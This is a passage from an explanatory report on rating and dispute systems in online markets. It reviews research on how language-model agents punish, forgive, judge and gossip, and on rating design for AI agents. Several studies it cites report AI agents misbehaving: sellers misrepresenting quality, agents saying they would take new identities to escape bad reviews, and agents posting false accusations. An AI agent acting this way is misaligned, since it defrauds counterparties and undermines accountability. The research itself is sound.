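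Neither law fully protects a truthful buyer. She may not know whether a threat to sue is groundless, and a lawyer's advice could cost more than the lens. Many buyers would probably take the review down. A site can help by telling buyers about these rules when they write a review, and by asking them why if they later remove it.

### Removal, a public reply or a ruling

Instead of removing a rating, a site can let the seller post a reply below it. The buyer doesn't have to agree to anything, so neither side has anything to trade, and later customers can read both accounts. But a dishonest seller loses nothing by falsely blaming the carrier, so they still have to guess who is telling the truth.

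A reply is more useful if the site can confirm part of it, for example that the seller refunded 35 three days after the complaint. The site could then mark the complaint as resolved without deleting it. In the earlier example, a cheat who spends 30 on making amends must lose about another 25 for cheating to be unprofitable. A resolved complaint that stays visible and costs him 25 in lost business would be enough, and he would still be much better off than with an unresolved one that costs 90. A blackmailer would also have less to offer in exchange for payment, because the complaint would stay visible even after he agreed to mark it as resolved.

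A neutral arbiter can help with false ratings, which stay on the record even when they are labeled resolved. eBay has experimented with panels of volunteer buyers and sellers who judge disputes. The workload can be enormous. Papanastasiou and colleagues cite a figure of more than 60 million disputes a year on eBay alone.

An arbiter also makes mistakes, and removing even a small share of deserved marks can weaken deterrence, because a cheat is far more likely to get a mark than an honest seller. Suppose sellers contest every mark, and the arbiter removes 80% of the false ones but also 10% of the deserved ones. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.05, honest sellers are much better off, but the expected cost of cheating falls slightly, from 49.5 to 47.7. If e is 0.15, arbitration raises that cost from 40.5 to 45.9. With these error rates, arbitration strengthens deterrence only if honest sellers would otherwise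 get a bad mark in more than 7.5% of their trades.

Arbitration may also make traders less willing to settle on their own. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues point out that researchers have long seen this problem in labour disputes and other offline conflicts. A site could reduce it by accepting a case only after the seller has had a chance to resolve the complaint.

The arbiter must also be independent of the platform's commercial interests. A large seller brings in fees every day and may appear in hundreds of disputes, while the buyer may appear in only one. Researchers at the Rotterdam School of Management, who studied disputes over contract work, recommend assigning cases at random and keeping arbiters separate from the sales staff.

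## Do AI agents punish, retaliate and forgive as people do?

People who get a bad rating may be angry, ashamed or worried about their next sale, and most of the rules described so far are meant to allow for that. An AI agent may react differently. Buyers could complain freely about an agent that never took revenge, so they would hardly need blind ratings. But if an agent never forgave, a single lost parcel could end a trading relationship for good.

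Researchers have tested AI agents as players who can punish a partner, as judges who say whether someone behaved well, and as gossips who tell others about it. Most of these agents run on language models, which learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits of revenge and forgiveness.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Programs can learn to punish without being trained on text. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs tried different prices and came to favour those that had earned the most. They couldn't communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one undercut the others, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually rose again.

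This is punishment followed by forgiveness, much like excluding a seller for a few periods after a black mark. The programs needed only a record of which prices had been profitable, not anger. The punishment was also bad for customers, because the "cheating" it punished was charging a lower price.

Those programs practised one game for a very long time. A language-model agent usually gets no such practice and has to work out from a written description how to treat a partner who has cheated.

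### One betrayal between regular partners

Early tests of how language models react to betrayal gave conflicting results. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Akata and colleagues in which agents often defected for good after a single betrayal. The best-known case is GPT-4, a model from 2023. But *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fontana and colleagues in which earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

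In a market, an agent that never forgave would start a lasting feud over one lost parcel, and one that forgave nearly everything would encourage cheating.

Tewolde and colleagues ran their own experiments on newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, with the 2024 model GPT-4o for comparison. They tested two versions of Gemini, one that reasoned in writing before answering and one that didn't. They told every agent to maximise its own points and called the two moves A0 and A1.

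In the prisoner's dilemma the agents played, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. When agents played a single round, all the newer models defected almost every time, and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. When agents kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds and had an 80% chance of another round after each one, they cooperated on about 77% of moves.

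This means few pairs can have spent most of their time in a feud. But it isn't direct evidence of forgiveness, because two agents that never cheat each other have nothing to forgive. A direct test would make one agent cheat once and then cooperate, and count how many rounds its partner takes to cooperate again.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. With regular partners, the surviving mix of models reached 99% of the gains from full cooperation, averaged over four games. Agents that could keep up cooperation therefore did better than those that exploited their partners. In single rounds, this selection drove out the more cooperative agents.

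### A partner's record helped less than a regular partner

The same models cooperated less when they changed partners every round and had to rely on records. One version of the record showed the partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done before they met, and so on.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played a public goods game in groups of three, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who can then share the return or keep it. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each has an incentive to name a number just below the other's.

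The table shows the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the agents achieved. The figures for single games are calculated from the study's average payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Same partners every round | 77% | 33% | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| New partners, simple record | 41% | 17% | 67% | 4% | 32% |
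| New partners, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2% | 23% |

In the trust game, the two players' combined payoff depends only on whether the first player invests. The 67% therefore counts all investments, even those where the second player kept everything.

The Penn State students who played the buyer and seller game also completed fewer trades when they relied on feedback than when they had regular partners. So people, like machines, can respond less to reputation than to repeated contact. But Tewolde and colleagues cite another experiment, by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

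More surprisingly, the fuller record did worse than the simple one in all four games. In theory it should help, because it gives an agent what it needs to tell a justified refusal from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with an unlimited record of this kind, and a high enough chance of further rounds, a standing rule can keep selfish players cooperating. They suggest that the agents couldn't make good use of the extra information, or of how the prompt presented it. People also tend to judge by simpler rules, such as whether someone cooperated last time.

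### Defection against past defectors

Agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. Tewolde and colleagues give this figure in their discussion of the reputation games, where the partner had usually cheated someone else or refused to cooperate with a cheater. The figure therefore probably doesn't describe retaliation between regular partners.

In the public goods game, the figure is also weak evidence of punishment. With the simple record, only 17% of moves in that game were cooperative, so an agent that ignored its partners' records would also have defected more than 80% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents defected in 59% of moves overall, so a rate of 80% or more against past defectors does suggest that agents treated them differently.

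Agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. But agents lacked a history only in the first round, when everyone was new, so the difference may just reflect a general decline in cooperation over time. If agents do treat newcomers better than traders with good records, an agent would gain by changing its name after every trade.

A longer expected future didn't increase cooperation either. With the simple record, the share of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. Under the deterrence condition, a longer future should instead make cheating less attractive.

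One possible reason is that bad records spread, as they do under image scoring. Suppose all agents cooperate in round 1. After that, they cooperate 90% of the time with partners who cooperated in the last round and 10% of the time with partners who defected. Cooperation then falls to 82% in round 3 and 57% in round 10, and eventually to 50%. Bad records therefore have more time to spread in a game with a 90% chance of another round, which lasts ten rounds on average, than in one with a 70% chance, which lasts 3.3. This can be only part of the explanation, though, because the three shares did not fall steadily with the fuller record (47%, 36% and 41%).

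The agents' written reasoning gives little sign of a wish to punish. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' reasons into 15 categories. In the reputation games, agents cited uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of decisions. They did not cite reciprocity, a wish to reward or punish the other player's behaviour, though they occasionally did with regular partners. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a model's choice, but the lack of a stated wish to punish fits the payoffs here. Defecting against a likely defector earns an agent 1 instead of 0, so a purely selfish agent would do it too.

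### Paying to punish in a public goods game

Fines are a better test of whether agents want to punish, because imposing them costs the punisher something. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had agents play a public goods game with the same group size, payoffs and price of punishment as the earlier worked example for human players. The agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens in each, and could fine each other in only one of the two conditions.

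All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024. Teo used six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Size (billions of parameters) | Last contribution, no fines | Last contribution, with fines | Extra punishment per token contributed | Correlation of punishment received and later given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
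| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The option to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, but it slightly lowered them among the agents at every size.

This may be partly because some of the models punished the wrong members. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more drew more punishment. The largest model tended to fine low contributors instead, as most people do, and the other two sizes showed almost no pattern. Teo calls these results unstable because they also changed a lot with the wording.

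Free riders in human groups sometimes punish high contributors in revenge for earlier fines. Revenge can't explain why agents with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors heavily in the first round, because no one had been fined yet. The agents with 7 billion parameters instead punished low contributors more in the first round, though they punished high contributors more over the whole game.

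The last column of the table gives the correlation between the punishment agents gave and the punishment they had received in the round before. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two were exactly proportional, and 0 that they were unrelated. All six values are close to 0, which seems to support Teo's conclusion that the agents don't retaliate from one round to the next.

But the prompts gave the agents almost no chance to retaliate. The message that asked an agent to punish listed only what each member had contributed in the current round, not any fines from earlier rounds. Even an agent that remembered its fines couldn't have known whom to blame, because punishers stayed anonymous. The correlations would therefore probably be close to 0 however inclined a model was to retaliate.

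The measurement was also imprecise. The agents answered in free text, and the program that read their answers recorded a punishment of zero when it couldn't find a number. Teo thinks this hardly affects the correlations, but mistaken zeros would tend to weaken any real link between punishment received and punishment given.

Calling the fine a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment" made no consistent difference to contributions, so the agents didn't contribute less just because the wording was harsh.

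### Models as judges of other people's behaviour

A platform might also use a language model to decide who deserves a bad mark. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested 21 models on 43,200 short cases. In each case, one person either helped another, for example with money or food, or refused. The prompt stated whether the model already had a good or bad opinion of the second person, and the model then had to label the first person good or bad.

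When the recipient was good, nearly all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. Only Llama 2 7B, one of the oldest and smallest, approved of donors almost regardless of whether they helped. When the recipient was bad, most models still approved of helping but disagreed with each other about refusing. Their judgements of refusals fell between image scoring, which counts every refusal as bad, and simple standing, which counts refusing a bad recipient as acceptable. In most model families, newer and larger versions came closer to simple standing.

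A few models followed other rules. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, under which helping a bad recipient also counts as bad. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no consistent rule for bad recipients. Nearly all the models' judgements of the same behaviour also varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background suggested by the names, and varied more with the situation.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who adopted such judgements and copied whichever behaviour brought the greatest benefit. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and everyone shared one record of reputations. People cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning, which condemns any dealings with a bad recipient.

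When each person kept private opinions instead, the rule used by Llama 3.3 70B led to almost no cooperation. The rule used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, led to moderate cooperation with either kind of record. These results agree with the earlier ones on stern judging. A platform that uses one model to keep one record might therefore get good results from a judge that would do great harm if each trader ran a separate copy.

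As a judge, GPT-4o came close to following the simple standing norm, but it sometimes approved when a donor refused to help a recipient with a good reputation. In the simulation, these small errors were enough to keep cooperation low.

### Judging punishment in groups

Wei and colleagues, whose theory of group cooperation appeared earlier, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of a member of a group of three who either contributed to the common pool or held back. The prompt gave the reputations of all three members and called the two actions X and Y. Each model judged each case 50 times.

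With only this information, both models made judgments much like those of image scoring, approving of contributing and disapproving of holding back almost regardless of who else was in the group.

The researchers then added background to the prompt. In one version, they described what the leading eight rules have in common. In the other, they explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, and that holding back could be acceptable. Both versions made the models more likely to approve of holding back, especially when the other two members were both bad. But the models still approved in only a minority of runs when just one was bad, which is the "one bad, halt" case that matters most in the researchers' theory.

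Wei and colleagues describe such judges as overly forgiving, and they are too lenient towards people who help cheats. But they are harsh on people who refuse to help cheats, so their verdicts could set off the chain of misread refusals described earlier.

The models' reluctance may be reasonable, because holding back in a group with one good and one bad partner also hurts the good one. This may explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem stricter about refusals than the trend among the 21 older models suggests, since a refusal in those cases hurt only one person. The abstract description of the group game may also have contributed.

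Instructions meant to increase cooperation could also reduce it. Pires and colleagues told four models that their verdicts would influence other people's choices and that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, which led to less cooperation than simple standing in the simulation with a shared record. When the models were asked to put themselves in the donor's place, Phi-4 judged refusals more leniently, while Llama 3.1 8B moved towards shunning.

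### Gossip about good and bad partners

Agents can also judge each other while they trade. Ren and colleagues built RepuNet, a system in which each agent keeps a written opinion of itself and of the others, along with a score from −1 to 1. After an encounter, an agent decides whether to tell others about it and whether to deal with that partner again.

In tests using a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, cooperation broke down without RepuNet and lasted with it. Agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut their links to agents that exploited others.

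The agents preferred to pass on good reports rather than bad ones, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. However, people's online ratings are mostly positive too. Good reports may also have been more common because most encounters went well once cooperation had taken hold. The shortage of bad reports apparently didn't protect cheats, probably because their victims could stop dealing with them.

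In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a donation game in which no pair met twice. The agents again had to pursue their own long-term gain. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to strong criticism. Other agents could read the messages but didn't see what the donor had done. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

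| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

The first four count as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the lower ones in the last column are uncertain. The 69% for Qwen3, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

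When a donor refused to help, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models mostly commented neutrally. Three of the four chat models still cooperated at least 94% of the time, so high cooperation didn't require criticism. A neutral message that a donor gave nothing may be enough to warn the next agent.

The researchers also added an agent that always defected and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as reports about it spread. In another test, two defectors praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, because they checked the messages against their own experience.

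Replacing the messages with a bare 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents knew in advance which number meant "good". Even when they did, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

Gossip seems to have worked better here than records did in CoopEval, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show that gossip was the reason. Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed several. Zhu's agents also gave much more weight to the future and reflected on their strategy after each round. When the researchers lowered that weight, the agents generally cooperated less, as the deterrence condition predicts.

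### Harsh players, lenient judges and little revenge

These studies suggest that language models are harsh when playing, lenient when judging, and rarely vengeful, but much of this probably comes from what the researchers asked the agents to do and what the games allowed.

The harsh players were told to earn as much as possible in games where defecting earned more in any single round. The lenient judges had nothing to gain or lose, and could approve of generosity at someone else's expense. The players and judges therefore differed in incentives as well as role, and none of these studies tested the same model in the same situation as both a player and an outside judge. Zhu and colleagues came closest, since their agents acted as donors and also commented on others. Their reasoning models criticised defectors and stopped helping persistent ones, so models aren't always lenient when they judge.

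The conclusion about revenge is the weakest. Most of the experiments gave an agent little opportunity to strike back at whoever had punished it.

| Experiment | How an agent can punish | Can the target strike back at the punisher? |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, same partner | Defect in a later round | Yes, by defecting in turn |
| Tewolde and colleagues, new partners | Defect against an agent with a bad record | Only if they happen to meet again |
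| Teo | Pay for a fine | No, because fines are anonymous |
| Zhu and colleagues | Criticise the donor in public | Hardly, because they never meet again |
| Ren and colleagues | Spread a bad report or cut the link | Possibly, with a bad report of its own |

None of these games reproduces the situation after the lens sale, where a seller reads a complaint, knows who wrote it and can rate her in return.

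The choice of model also matters. Teo cites a comparison by Affonso (2026) of 25 models in 38 games, in which the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. But the game can matter more. With the simple record in CoopEval, average earnings ranged from 20% to 40% of the gains from full cooperation across models, and from 4% to 67% across the four games. Reasoning before answering made less difference than one might expect, as Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds with or without it.

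Many of the tested models are old, so results for particular models may be a poor guide to the agents people use today. The 2025 study of judges includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 2, and Teo's agents are small models from 2024. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. Developers have since replaced even Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are among the newest models tested.

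The way reasoning models respond to incentives may be more lasting. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, they cooperated only when a good reputation benefited them. If newer agents do the same, they will retaliate mainly where a site's rules make it profitable. eBay's old procedure for mutual withdrawal could make it profitable, because a cheat could leave a revenge rating and then offer to withdraw it if the victim withdrew theirs. An agent told to maximise its owner's income might discover this tactic without any anger. None of these experiments let agents make such a trade, so this remains a prediction.

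## How should ratings among AI agents be designed?

In most of the experiments described so far, each agent kept one name and one model for the whole game. In an open market, an agent's operator (the person or firm that runs it) can switch it to another model at any time, run many copies of it, or delete it and register a new one. As a result, an agent's good record may reveal little about its future behavior, and its operator may lose nothing if it gets a bad one.

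### What ratings assume about a trader

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) conclude from such differences that markets can't simply transfer human rating systems to language-model agents. They list eight conditions for reputation to work. The rated trader must keep one identity, behave consistently over time, continue dealing with the market, and stand to lose a lot by giving up its identity. Others must be able to observe its behaviour, and both sides must remember what happened. Punishment must matter to the trader, and others must learn from seeing it.

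People meet these conditions fairly well because each has one body, which nobody can copy or exchange. An AI agent is made of parts, such as a model, written instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them while keeping the agent's name. The model doesn't change with use, so a punished agent can learn from the punishment only through notes in its memory, which the operator can delete. Hu and colleagues conclude that ratings of such agents are systematically misleading, and that markets should restrict and monitor agents instead.

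The argument for starting a new record is most convincing when an operator replaces an agent's model. Suppose 2% of an agent's first 500 deliveries were bad, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that gets 20% wrong. After 50 more deliveries, the agent's record shows 20 bad deliveries out of 550, or 3.6%. A record that started at the switch would show 20%.

Hu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact set-up, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how small a change should count. An agent's memory may change with every trade, so a strict rule would leave it with no record. A strict rule would also let an operator erase a bad record by changing one line of the agent's instructions.

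A market could avoid this by keeping two records. One would cover the agent's current version and restart after a major change, so that buyers could predict how that version will behave. The other would cover the operator and never restart, so that carelessly switching models would still hurt the operator.

The operator's record also helps when an operator runs many copies of an agent. If 100 copies share one name, a bad delivery by one warns buyers about the others, so buyers learn more than usual. But an operator can hide cheating by giving each copy its own name. Suppose 20 copies each have a 10% chance of cheating in any trade, and 60% of cheated buyers complain. After ten trades each, about 11 copies still have clean records, and the operator can close the other nine and advertise those 11.

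### Who bears the loss

A bad rating can deter cheating even if the agent doesn't mind it. In the earlier deterrence model, the loss only has to reach someone who can change what the seller does. An operator who loses customers has a reason to fix the agent's instructions or buy a better AI model.

Hu and colleagues accept a similar argument for companies. A company has no body, but its reputation works because shareholders lose wealth and employees lose jobs. They also accept that operators can answer for agents as long as customers can identify the operator, which they think is true of today's commercial services. They expect this to become harder in two situations.

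A shop's agent may hire a second agent, which hires a third, and the person who ends up with the blame may have had little understanding or control of what went wrong. A market could make each operator answer to its own customer and let it recover the loss from the next operator in the chain, as a building contractor does with subcontractors.

Other agents may have no owner, for instance because someone abandoned them while they were still running. For these, Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. Such a corporation could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, so a cheated buyer could sue it.

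A deposit is a simpler remedy. Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, though they consider this economic regulation rather than reputation. In the deterrence model, a seller had to lose about 55 when caught to be deterred from cheating for a gain of 30, so a deposit of about 55 would be enough for one trade. But an agent can cheat a hundred buyers at once, so it would need a separate deposit for every open trade.

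### Speed, shared errors and automatic revenge

Two dealers who swap goods once a week and each err in 1% of their moves can expect their first mistake after about a year, while two agents that trade once a minute with the same error rate can expect it within an hour. If both agents follow tit-for-tat, each then loses about half a point per trade to the feud, or 240 points during the eight hours their operators are asleep. Under the generous version, the feud ends after about three trades, however often they trade. A site can also suspend trade between two agents after several bad trades in a row and alert their operators.

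Speed also makes it easier to build up a good reputation in order to commit a single large fraud. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent could complete many small trades in a few hours and then cheat on a large one. A rating system should therefore weight ratings by the value of the trade, or show buyers the largest deal an agent has honoured.

Many agents may also make the same mistakes because they run on the same models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which most of the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If five independent judges each misjudge 5% of cases, a majority is wrong in only about 0.1% of cases. If all five run on one model and make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 5% of cases.

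Shared errors do limit the spread of punishment. In the models of private judgement, punishment spread because observers disagreed about who was bad. Agents that all wrongly judge a trader to be bad won't punish each other for refusing to trade with him. But the innocent trader is worse off, because no agent still thinks well of him.

Retaliation could become more common if operators adopted it as a policy. Only about a quarter of eBay's coin sellers answered a negative rating with one of their own. An operator could instruct all its agents to do so, without any anger, if this frightened critics into silence. Under the laboratory fines, each point costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, so guaranteed retaliation of equal size would raise the punisher's total cost from 1 to 4.

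But such a policy would also be easier to detect than revenge by many individual sellers. A site could compare how often an operator's agents give bad ratings after receiving one with how often they give them when they rate first. An operator can just as easily forbid its agents to retaliate.

Delivery logs could reduce the risk of a quarrel starting by accident. When agents trade files or data, a site can record what one sent and the other received. If this raised a cheat's chance of being marked from 60% to 95% and lowered an honest seller's from 5% to 1%, a mark would need to last only five periods, instead of nine, to deter cheating for a gain of 30. The share of honest sellers with a visible mark would fall from 37% to 5%. Logs can show whether a translation arrived on time, but they can't show whether it reads well.

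### The ERC-8004 registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The first draft appeared in August 2025. The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services, and the reputation registry records feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone rerun a job.

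In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it, and a later draft kept this requirement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in use since 29 January 2026, in which anyone may rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. Raters don't need to have dealt with the agent or put down a deposit.

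An agent can therefore no longer silence a client by withholding authorisation, but the change makes revenge easier. Under the older rule, an agent could rate a client only if that client had authorised it, so most critics were safe. Now an agent can read a complaint and immediately give the client a bad rating, if the client is also a registered agent. These are in effect open two-sided ratings, which led eBay users to retaliate or stay silent.

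Agents have had little opportunity for such revenge so far. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of registered agents had received no ratings. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and registered agents rarely rated each other.

A rater can revoke a rating without anyone's consent. The registry then leaves it out of the average but keeps it on the record, marked as revoked. Anyone can add a response, for example to show that the agent paid a refund. These rules avoid the bargaining that mutual withdrawal caused on eBay, but they allow blackmail. A blackmailer on a shopping site usually has to buy the product first, while one using the registry pays only the fee for recording a rating, a few cents at most.

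Low fees also help fake raters. The table shows what Xiong and colleagues found on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters with signs of coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
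| Rated agents left without ratings if those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A monitoring service might rate agents from several accounts, so coordinated ratings don't prove fraud. But a buyer can't tell such a service from an operator who praises his own agents. Many of the rated agents may not be working. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description with at least one service. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) describes early adoption on Ethereum as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

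A single rating can move an agent's average almost anywhere, because the registry accepts nearly any number. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, a rater can move the average to t by entering (n + 1) × t − n × m. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even honest ratings don't form a meaningful average, because some raters use a five-point scale, others use a hundred-point scale, and a few enter revenue in dollars.

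The later draft limited scores to between 0 and 100, which prevents this trick but doesn't stop an attacker with many accounts. The attacker would need about 1,550 ratings of zero to bring the same agent's average down to 50, which would cost about $85 at Ethereum's median fee or $4 at Base's.

Buyers can choose whose ratings to count. The drafters expected other services to emerge that judge the raters, but Xiong and colleagues found none in place yet. Raters can choose to attach proof of payment, but *AgentValve* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that more than 98% of ratings contain neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Requiring a payment would make it more expensive to attack a rival, because the attacker would have to buy from it. It would do less to stop operators from praising their own agents, because an operator who pays his own agent from another account gets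 the money back.

*AgentValve* proposes limiting fake accounts by the amount of trust honest agents give them. If honest agents give a group of accounts 100 units of trust in total, the group can't raise that limit by adding a thousand accounts that vouch for each other. Honest newcomers might also struggle to get started, because nobody trusts them yet.

The later draft acknowledges that fake accounts can inflate ratings and that the registry can't guarantee that an agent is harmless or works as advertised. Its security section doesn't mention false attacks on honest agents, revenge ratings, frightened clients or payments for revoking a complaint. The design also leaves the identity problem unsolved. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can replace the program behind a registered name and keep the ratings. The name is also a transferable token, so whoever buys it acquires the record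 too.

### Ratings and warranties in a simulated market

Ratings punish a cheating seller later, through lost business, while a warranty can do so at once. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a market that had only ratings with one that also had warranties. Its simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ran each market five times, with the model GPT-4o playing ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds.

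Sellers chose between two qualities and could advertise either one, whatever they delivered. The simulation fixed the prices.

| Delivered as advertised | Seller's cost | Price | Value to buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A seller who passed off low quality as high made 6, and the buyer lost 4. To warrant a claim of high quality, the seller put 8 into escrow, an account that neither side controls. The buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and received the 8 if it was false. A cheating seller who was challenged therefore lost 2 overall, and the buyer gained 3. If buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims, sellers earned less on average by cheating under a warranty than by honestly selling high quality.

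| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality goods sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Warranties reduced the share of fraudulent sales from about 13% to 3%. Sellers also produced more high-quality goods, which probably accounts for most of the increase in buyers' and sellers' earnings. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which warranties also reduced cheating by language-model sellers when the buyers were people.

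The comparison isn't a fair test of ratings, however. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller who knew this and cared only about money would have cheated every time. GPT-4o cheated far less, perhaps because it was told in its instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment can't show how well ratings work when cheats lose customers. It also didn't test retaliation, because only buyers gave ratings.

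Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers in the ratings-only market what they would do in hypothetical situations. All of them said they would sell low quality in a final round, and 63% said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. These answers show that the model recognises both opportunities, but the questions described them explicitly and offered only two choices, so the percentages don't predict how often agents would take those opportunities.

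Warranties kept fraud low under most of the financial pressures that Lei and colleagues tested. After messages about higher platform fees or an urgent debt, fraudulent sales with warranties averaged one per run or fewer. Only messages about a price war weakened the effect, with fraudulent sales averaging 8.0 with warranties and 9.8 without, which is no clear difference with only five runs. Sellers could choose not to offer a warranty, and since everything sold anyway, cheating without one remained profitable.

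### One disputed translation

Rules for agents could combine such a warranty with the protections developed for people. Nobody appears to have tested the full combination, but the table shows which individual rules have some supporting evidence.

| Rule | Evidence from people | Evidence from language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stake on a delivery that the site can check | Human buyers with model sellers | Lei and colleagues |
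| Blind submission | RentACoder, Airbnb and the Cologne laboratory | None known |
| Reasons and evidence with each complaint | Messages in punishment games, without proof | Messages in gossip games, without proof |
| Graded and expiring marks | Used on many sites; main support from theory | None known |
| Refusals to trade don't count as offences | Main support from theory | Simulations based on models' judgements |
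| Arbiter | Used on many sites; main support from theory | None known |

Suppose a publisher's agent orders a Spanish translation of a 40-page manual and asks the translation agent to leave legal notices in English. As in the earlier buyer and seller game, the price is 35, the translation is worth 50 to the publisher, and producing it costs the seller 20. The translation agent leaves six pages of a software licence in English because it counts a licence as a legal notice, but the publisher's agent doesn't.

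**Verified delivery.** Before the work starts, the publisher's agent pays the 35 into escrow and the translation agent stakes 10 on a complete delivery. The site stores the order and a digital fingerprint of each file, so neither side can change them later. Skipping six pages saves the translation agent about 3, so the stake alone makes this unprofitable if more than 30% of such cases are successfully challenged. The main cost is the money this ties up, since an agent with 1,000 open orders would need 10,000 in stakes.

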